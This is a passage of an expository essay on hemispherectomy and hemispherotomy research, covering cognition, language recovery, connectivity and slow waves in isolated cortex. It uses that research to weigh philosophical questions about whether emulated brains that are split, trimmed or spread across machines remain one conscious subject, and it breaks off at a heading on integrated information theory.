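Average IQ was almost the same whether patients had lost the left hemisphere (73.5) or the right (73.1). Of the 21 patients with both verbal and nonverbal scores, 18 did better on the verbal tests. The three exceptions had all developed Rasmussen's encephalitis in the left hemisphere at age five or six, after they had learned to talk. Their verbal IQs were all lower than those of the eight patients with porencephaly on the left, whose right hemispheres probably had to take on language from the start.

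In people who grow up relying on one hemisphere, language often seems to develop at the expense of spatial skills. Researchers call this the crowding effect. It may partly explain the low performance scores, but slow hand use may also lower them, since many performance tests are timed and these patients usually have only one good hand.

Six of the 22 patients were at least 18 when they had the operation, and their average IQ of 72.5 was close to the younger patients' 73.6. This is weak evidence that adults cope as well as children, because every patient in the study had become ill by the age of ten. The average may also be too high for hemispherotomy patients in general, because everyone in the study had to lie still in a scanner for about ten minutes, and the four patients without scores may have been too impaired to test.

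### Brain networks in one hemisphere

In *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*, Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) scanned six high-functioning adults who had lost a hemisphere between the ages of three months and 11 years. Four had lost the right and two the left, and their average IQ was 91. The researchers divided the remaining hemisphere into 200 small areas in seven known networks, such as those for vision, movement and attention. They compared the functional connectivity of these areas with that of a single hemisphere in six matched controls and in 1,482 other healthy adults.

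Connectivity within each network was about normal, so one hemisphere can contain the usual set of networks, even though most of them normally span both. Connectivity between networks was unusually high, and in four of the six patients it was above the 95th percentile of the large comparison group.

The stronger connections between networks might help one hemisphere do the work of two, or they might mean that the networks are no longer well separated. Kliemann and colleagues noticed that the patients with the most cognitive difficulty tended to have the most unusual connectivity. This fits the second explanation better, but six patients are too few to settle the question.

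### Right or left, child or adult

The closest human case to a healthy adult losing a hemisphere overnight is a previously healthy man who lost nearly all of his right hemisphere to a stroke at 39 (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022, *Case Report*). Brain swelling at first reduced his Glasgow Coma Scale score to 5, where 15 is normal. Three years later, he returned to part-time work as a graphic designer.

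At 45 he was fully alert and spoke fluently. He scored 26 out of 30 on a general test of cognition, with full marks for language, attention and knowing where and when he was. His left arm and leg were still weak, and he could not see to his left. He had trouble with spatial tasks and recognized only 8 of 20 incomplete pictures, where people normally recognize about 13. A few parts of his right hemisphere had survived, mostly near the midline at the back. His left hemisphere showed the same strong connectivity between networks that Kliemann's patients had, but nobody had scanned him before the stroke.

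Losing the left hemisphere is usually much worse for language, at least at first. Hertz Pannier (2002) cites six right-handed children who had a left hemispherectomy for Rasmussen's encephalitis between the ages of 7 and 14. All six had complete aphasia immediately afterwards, but within a year they understood language as well as before the operation.

Speaking well again can take longer. *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) summarizes results for six children who had left-sided operations between the ages of four and eight. Their verbal comprehension became normal after three to eight years, but they still had trouble judging grammar, repeating words and producing sentences.

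An Italian boy known as EB lost his left hemisphere at two and a half. According to *Is a lone right hemisphere enough?* (2013), he had aphasia at first but regained most of his language within two years, and it was nearly normal at 14. *The Psychologist* reports that tests at 17 still found subtle problems with grammar and with naming pictures.

Recovery depends on more than age at surgery. *Surgical Treatment of Pediatric Epileptic Encephalopathies* describes a review of 43 children in which the cause of the illness predicted language better than age did. Age at surgery mattered only for children with acquired disease in the right hemisphere, and in that group the older children recovered better.

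Losing the left hemisphere can severely impair language if the patient has already used it for language for some time. Zaidel (1973) studied a girl whose left hemisphere was removed because of a tumour that developed after her language had largely or completely settled there. She understood speech fairly well but had great difficulty speaking, and could hardly read, write or do arithmetic.

The other patient was a man of 55 whose left hemisphere had been damaged in a car accident when he was five. In a Wada test, he kept speaking and following instructions while his left hemisphere was anaesthetized. But a left functional hemispherectomy, fifty years after the accident, left him with expressive aphasia (trouble producing language). *Aphasia after hemispherectomy in an adult with early onset epilepsy and hemiplegia* concludes that both of his hemispheres had been involved in language.

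### Whether the surviving hemisphere was a subject all along

Mora Leeb's right hemisphere, together with the structures beneath it, now supports a conscious subject. Blackmon claims, as he does about the Wada test, that a hemisphere like hers was already conscious on its own before the surgery. He concludes that every ordinary brain contains several minds.

The argument assumes that a thing's experiences depend only on its intrinsic physical properties. These are the properties it has in itself, regardless of what surrounds it. If two brains are physically identical, for example, they can't differ in experience just because one of them is in a different room. Many theories of mind accept this principle, though not all do. Given the principle, Blackmon argues as follows:

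1. Some patients experience the loss of a hemisphere.
2. This involves first experiencing interaction with that hemisphere, and later experiencing the lack of it.
3. The experience of interaction depends on the intrinsic properties of something that survives the operation, which must be the other hemisphere or part of it.
4. So the other hemisphere, or part of it, had experiences before the operation.

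Patients may not notice the loss, just as people can lose a wallet without noticing. The argument applies to both hemispheres, since either could be the one that survives. An ordinary person therefore has at least three minds, one for each hemisphere and one for the whole brain.

The weakest step in Blackmon's argument is the claim that the earlier experience belonged to the surviving hemisphere. Blackmon reasons that something that includes the lost hemisphere could not interact with it from outside and then lose it. But a person can lose an arm that was part of them. Likewise, the subject before surgery may have been the whole brain, which then lost half of itself. The patient would then have experienced a loss even if the surviving hemisphere had no separate experiences beforehand.

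A simpler argument avoids this problem. If the hemisphere is conscious after the operation, and was in the same internal state before it, then by Blackmon's principle it was conscious before too. In patients, the hemisphere's internal state is never quite the same before and after the operation, because it no longer receives signals from the other hemisphere.

They could be the same in an emulation. Engineers could save the state of the left half, record every message it receives for one minute, and then delete the right half. If they restarted the left half from the saved state and played it the recording, it would go through exactly the same steps. Suppose the left half is conscious during the replay. If experience depends only on what happens inside the simulated left half, it was also conscious in its own right while the right half was running.

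One could resist this conclusion by rejecting the principle and saying that a part is not a subject while it belongs to a larger conscious whole. The exclusion rule of integrated information theory implies this whenever the whole has more phi than the part. Similarly, if a drought shrinks a lake to its deep end, the deep end becomes a lake, but it was not a second lake before.

Blackmon thinks the Wada test makes a similar reply about persons awkward. If a hemisphere can be a person only when it works alone, a new person would seem to appear when the drug takes effect and disappear when it wears off. A defender could answer that one person shrinks and grows, as a lake does. Blackmon also points out that something can be conscious without being a person, as many animals are, so a rule about persons would not settle whether a hemisphere has experiences.

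The comparison with a lake is limited because we partly decide what counts as a lake, and we do not seem to decide whether a hemisphere feels anything. In the replay example, the left half would have its own experiences on the second run but not on the first, even though the same things happened inside it both times. That is hard to accept, but so is the alternative, because Blackmon's argument implies more than three minds.

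People also stay conscious when a small stroke kills some of their neurons, or when single neurons die naturally. By the same reasoning, your brain minus any one neuron is already conscious. So is your brain minus any larger group of neurons, as long as enough of it remains, which means your brain would contain billions of minds.

Nagel had the same worry about split-brain patients, and asked "Where is one to stop?" He thought that if the number of minds in a brain is largely arbitrary, there is little point in asking how many there are. Blackmon replies that the number need not be arbitrary, because there may be a minimum amount of brain that can support a mind. We didn't know what that minimum was to begin with.

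This reply addresses how small a mind can be, but not the problem of counting nearly the same mind many times. Your brain without one neuron and your brain without another would presumably have nearly identical experiences. If they are separate subjects, billions of subjects feel each of your headaches. We could avoid this by counting systems that share nearly all their parts and experiences as one subject. Each hemisphere might still count separately, since the two share no cortex. But we would need to know whether each hemisphere's experiences differed enough from the whole brain's to make it a separate subject, and cases of patients who have lost a hemisphere can't show that.

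Blackmon also considers the objection that the real subject is in the brainstem, which every patient keeps. He answers that all the planning and self-control done by the cortex would then be unconscious, a view with little scientific support. A more modest version of the objection is that a hemisphere can be conscious only together with the deep structures. If so, his argument would show at most two overlapping subjects, each made up of one hemisphere and the same brainstem.

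The operations are therefore good evidence that one hemisphere and the deep structures are enough to support a conscious subject, but they do not show how many subjects there were before surgery.

### Deleting an adult's left hemisphere overnight

Suppose a company runs an emulation of a healthy right-handed woman of 40. To reduce computing costs, its engineers pause the emulation, delete the simulated left hemisphere and restart the rest. If an emulation can be conscious at all, what would she experience after the restart?

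She would probably be unable to speak, move her right hand or see anything to her right. If she resembled Zaidel's patient, she would also lose nearly all her ability to read, write and do arithmetic. She might still understand many spoken words, recognize faces and sing. *The Role of the Right Hemisphere White Matter Tracts* also notes that the right hemisphere can produce some involuntary speech, so she might still say a few stock phrases. Because the deletion would cause no bleeding or swelling, she might be more alert than someone who had just had a massive stroke.

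The engineers could not be sure of this without testing which hemisphere handled her language. *When a Large Left Hemisphere Stroke is All Right for Language* describes a right-handed woman of 42 whose language survived a stroke that destroyed much of her left hemisphere. The engineers could get some warning by silencing each simulated hemisphere for a few minutes before deleting anything. But the 55-year-old's reassuring Wada test shows that such a test can miss what a hemisphere contributes.

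Children's recoveries are a poor guide to what would happen after the deletion. Many of these children had been ill for years, so the healthy hemisphere had begun to take over before the operation. The emulated woman's left hemisphere would have worked normally until it was deleted, and her right hemisphere would have spent 40 years specializing in other functions.

An adult's right hemisphere can take on some language. *Transcranial brain stimulation (TMS and tDCS) for post-stroke aphasia rehabilitation* cites adults who recovered well from aphasia caused by left-hemisphere damage, then got worse after right-hemisphere damage. But those adults may still have had some working language areas on the left, and the emulated woman would have none.

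Even if the emulation's synapses could change, the woman might need years of simulated time and a great deal of speech therapy to recover. Running the emulation at high speed could fit those years into a short period of real time, but she would still have to live through them.

### What the deep structures must still supply

All hemispherectomy patients keep the brainstem, which is needed for wakefulness, and they generally keep the whole cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. Engineers therefore could not expect an emulation to resemble one of these patients if they deleted everything to the left of the midline.

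Patients differ in what else they keep on the operated side. According to Kliemann and colleagues, an anatomical hemispherectomy often removes all the deep structures there, which would include that side's half of the thalamus. But *Ipsilateral and Contralateral Auditory Brainstem Response Reorganization in Hemispherectomized Patients* describes a version in which surgeons took out the cortex and the white matter beneath it. The human evidence suggests that the emulation could probably do without the left half of the thalamus, but it would need the right half and the brainstem.

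The deletion would also affect parts the engineers kept. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* reports that two patients had reduced blood flow in the disconnected hemisphere and in the opposite side of the cerebellum, which had lost its usual input. Some of the emulation's remaining neurons might also become less active. Engineers could feed them artificial signals at the usual average rate, but these would lack the information the left hemisphere used to send.

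### How much computing the deletion would save

The saving depends on what makes the emulation expensive. Of the brain's 86 billion neurons, about 69 billion are in the cerebellum and only 16 billion in the cortex, by the usual estimates. Deleting half of the cortex would remove about 8 billion neurons:

8 billion ÷ 86 billion ≈ 9 per cent

If every neuron took the same amount of computation to simulate, cutting the woman's emulation down to one hemisphere would save 9 per cent of the computation, and she would lose her speech and half of her sight. However, a typical cortical neuron receives thousands of synapses, while most cerebellar neurons receive only a handful. If the computation depended mainly on the number of synapses, the saving would be nearly half. Half of a model like the Shenzhen one might then fit on about 2,300 nodes instead of 4,608.

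The left hemisphere works mainly with the right half of the cerebellum, and deleting both from an emulation would remove about half of its neurons. But hemispherectomy patients keep both halves of the cerebellum, so their cases can't show whether deleting half of it as well would be safe.

Running the whole emulation at half speed would also halve the processing needed per hour of real time, without removing any of the woman's abilities. It would not reduce the memory needed, and each hour of her life would still take as much processing as before. But if the problem is a lack of processors, slowing her down is much better than deleting half of her brain.

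### A subject, the same person, and a worse life

If the emulation was conscious before the deletion, there would probably still be a subject afterward. EB and Mora Leeb are conscious without a left hemisphere. So, presumably, was Zaidel's patient, whose language had settled in the left hemisphere before she lost that hemisphere. Nagel thought nobody would call a person who had lost the left hemisphere an automaton just because they could no longer speak.

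It is harder to say whether that subject would be the same person. Families and hospitals treat hemispherectomy patients as the people they were before, but they can rely on the patient still having the same living body. The emulation has no such body, so it would have to count as the same person because it kept enough of her memories, character and plans. Some of these might survive only in a form she could no longer put into words.

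Copying makes this more difficult. Engineers could run the right half on one computer and the left half on another. Both would have come from the same woman, and each might seem to be her if the other did not exist. But the two could then live different lives, so they could not both be her, at least in the ordinary sense.

If the woman is one subject who has shrunk, she has suffered a terrible injury. Blackmon's argument would make the deletion more serious, because the left hemisphere would also have been a subject in its own right. The engineers would then have ended a conscious being, quite possibly the one that did most of the talking. A spoken "yes" beforehand would mostly show what the left hemisphere was willing to do, though the right hemisphere might have taken part in the decision.

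Even if she were clearly the same person, she would be much worse off. Patients accept the loss of a hemisphere because the operation may stop their seizures. *The role of early immunotherapy in Rasmussen's encephalitis* cites a group of 30 patients in which 81.5 per cent were free of seizures after one year and 55.6 per cent after ten. A healthy emulation would gain nothing comparable, so a patient's satisfaction with the operation is weak evidence that the deletion would be acceptable.

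Engineers who went ahead anyway should at least save the left half's final state, so they could restore it if she wanted it back. The simplest way to restore it would be to restart the whole emulation from that night, but this would erase whatever the right half had lived through since.

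## Hemispherotomy: a living hemisphere cut off from the world

Many surgeons now prefer hemispherotomy to removing a diseased hemisphere because it causes fewer complications. They cut the hemisphere's connections to the other hemisphere, the thalamus, the brainstem and the deep structures that help to control movement, but leave the tissue and its blood supply in place. The disconnected hemisphere no longer receives signals from the eyes or ears and can't move the body. Because it is still alive, the operation raises the question of what, if anything, it experiences, which doesn't arise when a hemisphere is removed.

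The isolation may be incomplete. In some patients, fibres that carry smell still reach the isolated cortex, and a few connections may survive through the hypothalamus and the crossing of the optic nerves.

In *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), Bayne, Seth and Massimini asked whether such a hemisphere could still be conscious. They define an "island of awareness" as a stream of consciousness that the senses do not shape and that no movement can express. Bayne is the philosopher who proposed the switch model of split-brain patients.

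Several conditions come close to this isolation. People who lose their sight can still dream in pictures. The anaesthetic ketamine can block sensation and make people unresponsive while they have vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. In the worst cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves outside the brain, patients lose all movement and much of their sensation, and can look brain-dead. Some later recall having been vividly conscious. But in all these people the cortex is still connected to the thalamus and brainstem, and an isolated hemisphere has lost those connections.

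### Networks that survive the operation

The first hints came from functional MRI. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* describes two boys who had their right hemisphere disconnected at ages 14 and 2. When researchers scanned them about three years later, the correlation between activity in their two hemispheres was only 0.09 and 0.03, while the medians for healthy children of similar ages were 0.50 and 0.75. Average blood flow in the isolated hemisphere was 37 per cent of normal in the older boy and 76 per cent in the younger. Activity there still followed the usual networks, including those for vision, hearing and movement.

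The two hemispheres still share blood vessels, which can create misleading correlations in these scans. In the younger boy, the isolated cortex seemed connected to the cerebellum, which the surgery should have made impossible. This link vanished when the researchers removed a large vein's signal from the data, but the networks within the isolated hemisphere remained.

The researchers also used a program on the older boy alone. They had trained it to distinguish minimally conscious patients, who may follow a command or track an object, from patients in a vegetative state, who show only reflexes. The program calculated a 96 per cent probability that his connected hemisphere belonged with the minimally conscious patients, and a 65 per cent probability that his isolated hemisphere did.

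The test is crude because the program could assign only two labels. It labeled the boy's connected hemisphere "minimally conscious", though he attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages. The paper also places the isolated hemisphere closer to the vegetative patients, which is hard to reconcile with a probability above one half.

Bauer and colleagues compared their 26 Bonn patients with 24 healthy people. They focused on the default-mode network, a set of brain areas that become more active when people daydream, remember or plan. They could analyse the isolated side in only eight patients, because in the others the original damage covered too much of the network.

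In those eight, activity at the back of the network still rose and fell with activity at the front, about as closely as in healthy people. Neither hemisphere's network correlated significantly with the other hemisphere. Some areas outside the network normally become less active when the network becomes more active. The main abnormality was that these negative correlations were weaker in the isolated hemispheres, though they were normal in the connected ones.

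The team also scanned two adults before surgery and again one and five months afterward. Each had one default-mode network across both hemispheres before surgery and a separate one on each side afterward. In one patient, though, the five-month scan no longer showed the isolated network's link to frontal regions.

Image processing may have blurred some signal across the midline, and both ends of this network lie close to it. But strong blurring should also have made the two hemispheres look correlated, and they did not.

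Bauer and colleagues regard default-mode activity as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Its necessity is open to doubt, because psychedelic drugs can disrupt the default-mode network in people who are having vivid experiences.

### Slow waves in awake children

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) was the first EEG study of isolated cortex in awake patients, and Bayne, Seth and Massimini all took part in it. The researchers analysed recordings of ten children from a hospital in Milan. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and the rear part of one in the other three. The recordings were made in the year before surgery and 7 to 35 months after it. The children lay awake on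 a bed or in a parent's arms, and some of the younger ones watched cartoons. The researchers discarded every stretch with epileptic activity.

They used two measures. The first was the strength of slow waves, at 0.5 to 2 cycles per second. The second, the spectral exponent, describes how steeply the power of the signal falls as frequency rises. If P is the power at frequency f, then roughly:

P(f) ∝ f^β

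The exponent, β, is normally negative. If β is −1, the power at 10 cycles per second is a tenth of the power at 1 cycle per second, and if β is −2, it is a hundredth. The exponent becomes more negative in deep sleep, under many anaesthetics and in the vegetative state. Earlier work suggests that it tracks consciousness even in people who cannot respond, such as those dreaming under ketamine.

After surgery, the disconnected cortex had stronger slow waves and a more negative exponent in all ten children. The connected side did not change significantly on either measure. The researchers compared the exponents with those of 44 healthy children who had fallen asleep during a daytime recording. By this comparison, the connected cortex looked awake, while the isolated cortex fell between the second and third stages of non-REM sleep, the third being the deepest. Before the operation, the same cortex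 had been closer to the lightest stage, so the children's original illness explains at most part of the slowing.

A child could therefore be watching a cartoon while half of their cortex was in a state like deep sleep. Unlike cortex in ordinary sleep, the isolated cortex had no spindles (short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus generates), and its slow waves were smaller and longer than those of sleeping children. Massimini said in Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* that cortex enters this state whenever it is disconnected, and called it a "default state".

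A plausible reason why slow waves accompany unconsciousness is that many cortical neurons briefly stop firing during each wave, which interrupts the complex exchanges that are necessary for experience according to several theories. But people whom researchers wake from non-REM sleep often report having experienced something. In three studies that Colombo and colleagues cite, people reported no experience after only 22 to 50 per cent of awakenings. In a survey of research on the deepest stage of non-REM sleep, the figure was about 70 per cent.

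The type of slow wave seems to matter too. Large, steep waves, probably triggered by arousing signals from below the cortex, tend to accompany dreams. Small, shallow waves that arise within the cortex tend to accompany reports of having experienced nothing. The isolated hemispheres' waves look more like the second type, but confirming this would take more than the 19 electrodes used in Milan. Strong slow waves can also occur in people who are awake and conscious, as in Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic disorder.

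Colombo and colleagues conclude that their results provisionally support the view that awareness is absent or reduced in the isolated cortex. Their earlier preprint, *Hemispherotomy*, went further and presented the results as a challenge to the idea that the operation might create islands of awareness. The later wording fits the evidence better because it leaves open the possibility that the isolated cortex has some awareness.

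### Why the scans and the EEG do not conflict

Normal-looking networks and deep-sleep waves can exist in the same tissue, because the networks also persist in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and even in coma. The networks probably depend partly on wiring, and the two boys' surgeons left the long fibre bundles within the hemisphere intact. The weaker negative correlations also fit the EEG results, since researchers have found a similar loss in anaesthetized people and in patients with disorders of consciousness. But the German and Italian teams studied different patients, so nobody has shown that the hemispheres with preserved default-mode networks also had slow waves.

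Neither method can detect experience directly. Researchers trust a measure of consciousness because it agrees with what people report, at the time or later, and an isolated hemisphere cannot report anything. In *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, Cecconi, Laureys and Annen compare this to judging a bird's health by human body temperature, since 40 °C is a sign of illness in a person but normal in a bird. In a reply published with the letter, Bayne, Seth and Massimini point out that we face the same difficulty with animals, and that an isolated hemisphere is at least made of neurons. They contrast this with AI systems on silicon, so their reply offers less help with an emulation.

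A better test would send a magnetic pulse into the isolated cortex and measure how complex the electrical response is. The response stays complex in people who are dreaming, including under ketamine, so the test does not depend on behaviour. Bayne and colleagues warn that stimulating a hemisphere prone to epilepsy carries risks. If the smell fibres survive, researchers could look for different responses to familiar and unfamiliar odours, although a brain might tell odours apart unconsciously.

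Theodor Rüber of the Bonn team imagines that an isolated hemisphere's experiences, if it has any, would be like dreaming. Bayne and colleagues leave open whether these experiences would belong to a second subject or to the patient, who would then have two streams of consciousness. The case for a second subject would be stronger here than in split-brain patients, whose hemispheres share a brainstem, a body and usually a view of the same room.

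### What keeps both halves of a split brain awake

The children's connected hemispheres had also lost their callosal fibres but stayed awake, so losing contact with the other hemisphere is not enough to cause the slow waves. The loss of input from below the cortex is the more likely cause.

Sleep recordings from split-brain patients support the same conclusion. Avvenuti, Handjaras and colleagues (2020), in *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation*, used 256 electrodes to record overnight brain activity in five people with a complete callosotomy and 24 healthy adults. Slow waves travel across the cortex during sleep, and 63 per cent of them crossed between the hemispheres in the healthy adults, compared with 37 per cent in the patients. One of a patient's hemispheres could therefore have noticeably more slow waves than the other at a given moment.

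Even so, Avvenuti and colleagues conclude that cutting the callosum is not enough to make one hemisphere sleep while the other stays awake, as happens in dolphins and some birds. The evidence is limited because all five patients took epilepsy drugs, and abnormal brain activity made sleep stages hard to score in four of them. Three neurological patients with an intact callosum, one of whom had epilepsy, did not show the same changes.

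The idea that the brainstem wakes the cortex is much older. Macmillan's *13-5 Neural Bases of Sleep* describes a 1949 experiment in which Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun stimulated the brainstem of anaesthetized cats, which replaced the large slow waves in the cortex with waking activity. *Telencephalic and rhombencephalic sleep in the cat* reports that after a cut through the brainstem, the part of the brain in front of the cut showed slow waves and spindles continuously, whether or not the rest of the animal was awake. Unlike the children, these cats had spindles, presumably because their cortex was still connected to the thalamus. Kittens with a similar cut later developed alternating sleeping and waking rhythms in the forebrain, so other deep structures may be able to take over some of the brainstem's role.

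Each half of a brain therefore probably needs arousing signals from below to be awake, and perhaps to be conscious. Sharing the source of those signals may not make the two halves one subject, since one alarm clock can wake two people. The shared brainstem explains why a split-brain patient's hemispheres are awake at the same time, but they would need to be awake whether they were one subject or two. The shared brainstem supports Bayne's view that the cortex depends on deeper systems for consciousness, but not his further claim that there is only one stream.

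Bayne and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the cortex might depend on these systems. If arousing signals only cause the cortex to become conscious, then electrical or chemical stimulation might replace them, and an isolated hemisphere could perhaps wake up. Alternatively, activity in the deep structures may be part of what consciousness consists of, in which case no amount of stimulation would make isolated cortex conscious. We can't learn which is right from hemispherotomy, because it cuts the hemisphere off from both the signals and the structures.

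### A fragment of an emulation that keeps running

If the computer running an emulation's right cortex lost contact with the computers running the rest but kept computing, this fragment would have no senses and no way to act, like an isolated hemisphere. If emulations can be conscious, the fragment might be in something like deep sleep, depending on how the engineers had simulated arousal.

If an emulated hemisphere received its arousing signals as messages from a simulated brainstem on another machine, cutting the connection would stop them. Slow waves might follow if the neuron models were detailed enough to produce them. Simpler models might just stop firing.

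An engineer might instead have represented arousal as a number in each cortical neuron that stands for the level of certain brain chemicals and stays the same until a message changes it. If the connection failed while the emulation was awake, the fragment would remain set to "awake". Software that covers for lost messages by inserting random signals at the usual rate could have a similar effect, with those signals playing the role of the cigarette in Bayne and colleagues' comparison.

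The cut-off computer might also be running its own simulated thalamus and brainstem. The fragment would then be more like a paralysed Guillain-Barré patient than a hemisphere after surgery, and we would have little reason to think it was unconscious.

The EEG evidence also does not show what isolated cortex does in its first waking minutes. The Milan study's earliest recording after surgery came seven months later, and earlier studies that compared the two sides used patients under general anaesthesia. A fragment that had been cut off for ten simulated seconds might still be much as it was before the failure.

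An emulation spread over thousands of machines could lose a piece much smaller than a hemisphere, and the size of the piece probably also matters. In animal experiments that Bayne and colleagues describe, isolated slabs of cortex measuring 10 by 6 millimetres were active only about once every 10 to 30 seconds. Slabs of 30 by 20 millimetres produced slow waves about once a second. A small simulated fragment might therefore be less active than a whole hemisphere, but only if it had lost its arousing signals too.

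Engineers could record every simulated neuron in the fragment and check for slow waves. They could also save a copy and test its response to a simulated pulse, without endangering a patient. But running the copy might create a second conscious fragment, and nobody knows whether thresholds from human brains would apply to either one. A fragment in distress could not tell anyone, so it would be safer to program each machine to save its state and pause as soon as it loses contact.

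## An emulation computed on several machines

While the network works, each simulated neuron in an emulation spread over many machines receives every spike it would have received on a single machine, at the same moment in simulated time. So unlike patients after surgery, who lack fibres, tissue or input, the emulation has lost nothing. The only difference is where the computing happens. If that alone could divide a subject, one emulated person could become two without any change in what they say, do or remember.

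### How simulators divide a brain

The software behind the Shenzhen model runs 16 processes on each of its 18,432 nodes. A process is a running program with its own memory. Each of the 294,912 processes holds an average of about 290,000 of the model's 86 billion neurons. According to Feng and colleagues, a process sends spikes to about 19,000 others on average, and the busiest sends them to nearly 92,000.

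Each connection in the model has a delay that represents the time a signal takes to travel along a fibre. The delays range from 1 to 354 time steps and average about 76. If a neuron fires at step 1,000 and one of its connections has a delay of 76, the spike must affect its target at step 1,076, so the software has 76 steps to deliver the message. The software sends the most urgent spikes first and uses spare capacity to send others early. Machines along the way bundle messages that are going in the same direction, because network links handle tiny messages inefficiently. If the message in this example arrives early, the software holds it until step 1,076.

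The order of events inside the model therefore does not depend on how fast the computers run. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes another model with 86 billion neurons, which took 65 seconds to simulate one second on 14,012 graphics processors.

Engineers divide the neurons among machines mainly to balance the work, so the divisions need not follow any boundary in the brain. The software in *Digital Twin Brain* evens out the number of synapses on each processor. The NEST simulator assigns neurons to processes in turn. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) points out that this method ignores the brain's spatial layout.

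If NEST's method divided an emulation between two machines, each would hold about half of the left hemisphere and half of the right, and roughly half of all connections would run between the machines. With 18,432 machines, more than 99.99 per cent of connections would run between machines. If two machines instead held one hemisphere each, only about one pyramidal cell in 44 would need to send callosal messages between them.

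A single machine is not a natural unit either. Each Shenzhen node has 608 processor cores, so an emulation that fit on one node could still be divided among hundreds of cores. Anyone who thinks physical separation divides a subject has to say whether the gaps that divide it are between cores, chips or cabinets.

### Why functionalists expect one subject

Functionalists think that experience depends on how a system's parts affect one another. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defines a system's functional organization as its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside input. His principle of organizational invariance states that two systems have the same kind of experiences if they share this organization in enough detail and are in corresponding states. He thinks the level of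 neurons is probably detailed enough for a brain.

This description does not include distance. Moving half of an emulation's neurons to a computer across the room doesn't change the organization, so the principle implies that the experiences stay the same, including whether they are felt together.

Chalmers defends the principle by imagining a man at a basketball game whose neurons are replaced one at a time by silicon chips that do the same job. If the man had no experiences once he was all silicon, then his consciousness either vanished when one particular neuron was replaced, which would require a strange law of nature, or faded along the way. Halfway through, he might see pale pink where he used to see bright red. But he would still insist that the players' shirts were bright red, because the chips do exactly what his neurons did. Chalmers finds it implausible that someone who is thinking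 clearly could be so wrong about his own experience, so he concludes that the experience would not fade.

A similar argument applies to location. Suppose that engineers move a running emulation's neurons to a second machine one at a time, and that the emulation contains two subjects by the time half have moved. Either moving a single neuron doubled the number of subjects, or the emulation gradually became less unified. Throughout the move, it would say that it experienced sights and sounds together and pass every test of whether it could combine them.

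People can be wrong about how unified they are. DDC, a split-brain patient who could not compare shapes across the midline, was often most confident when guessing. A test could reveal his mistake because surgery had changed how his brain worked, but no behavioural test could reveal the emulation's mistake.

When an ordinary computer runs a brain emulation, one processor does the work of many neurons in turn. Chalmers discusses a similar case, in which tiny people replace the neurons. They gradually take on more neurons each, keeping a written record of each neuron's state, until one person does all the work. He expects the experiences to continue as long as the records affect one another as the neurons did, and to belong to the system rather than to the person keeping the records.

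Chalmers accepts that the argument is not conclusive. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen replies partly by suggesting that it can be vague whether something is conscious. If there are borderline cases of consciousness, the half-silicon man may be one of them, and there may be no definite experience for him to be wrong about. Unity could also have borderline cases, as gradualists already believe. Under integrated information theory (IIT), the change can instead be sudden, because the theory's exclusion rule allows a tiny physical difference to change the number of minds.

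### When scattered neurons stop affecting one another

In Zuboff's 1981 work of philosophical fiction, *The Story of a Brain*, scientists keep a young man's brain alive in a bath after the rest of his body rots. They stimulate it to give him pleasant experiences. One night a drunken watchman falls against the brain and splits it into its two hemispheres.

The scientists first plan to join the severed neurons with wires. A colleague called Cassander worries that the hemispheres may have to be next to each other for the man to have a whole-brain experience. The others ask how the brain could possibly tell the difference. They drop the wires only because the signals would take slightly longer to cross, and radio has the same problem. (The software of an emulation can hide such a delay by holding simulated time back.)

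They then fit each hemisphere with a programmed cartridge that delivers the impulses that would have come from the other hemisphere, at exactly the right times. With wires or radio, a neuron firing on the left could still cause one to fire on the right, but the cartridges remove this causal connection between the hemispheres. Cassander objects again, and the others again ask how the brain could tell.

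After that there seems no reason to run both hemispheres on the same day. Ten centuries later, every neuron sits in its own bath and fires when its own cartridge triggers it, so no neuron causes any other to fire. Finally, a man named Spoilar realizes that by the same reasoning one neuron of each type, fired once, would be enough for every possible experience. Ordinary people's heads already contain such neurons, so the project is pointless. His own life might also be only such a scattered pattern, which would undermine his reasons for believing in brains.

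A functionalist can reject the cartridges without agreeing that the hemispheres need to be close together. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) describes a two-part system that helps show why. With its outside input kept at zero for simplicity, the system has two units, x and y, which swap values at every step. Unit x runs on one machine and unit y on another. A recording of what y did in an earlier run then replaces y's machine. In the two right-hand columns of the table, an experimenter sets x to 1 at the start.

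| Step | Live link | Recording of y | Live link, x set to 1 | Recording of y, x set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x = 0, y = 1 | x = 0, y = 1 | x = 1, y = 1 | x = 1, y = 1 |
| 1 | x = 1, y = 0 | x = 1, y = 0 | x = 1, y = 1 | x = 1, y = 0 |
| 2 | x = 0, y = 1 | x = 0, y = 1 | x = 1, y = 1 | x = 0, y = 1 |

The live system and the recording look identical unless someone interferes. If an experimenter changes x, y responds only when the link is live. In the recording, y does not depend on x, so part of the functional organization is missing. The live system keeps that organization however far apart the machines are.

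By this standard, a distributed emulation with working links is like the brain joined by wires or radio. This holds even if the software sends spikes ahead of time, because neurons have really fired those spikes. An emulated hemisphere that runs on recorded messages, as in the replay of the woman's left half, is like the brain run on cartridges.

The scientists' question is still awkward for functionalists. Suppose engineers replaced the live messages between two halves with identical recordings for one second. Every simulated neuron would do exactly what it would have done otherwise. If this divided the subject, neither half could notice, but Chalmers's argument depends on people generally being able to notice large changes in their experience. He could answer that he means only people whose minds are working normally, which excludes a system that has lost the links between its halves. That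 answer is consistent, but it makes unity depend on how the halves would have responded to events that never happened.

### What integrated information theory implies about hardware

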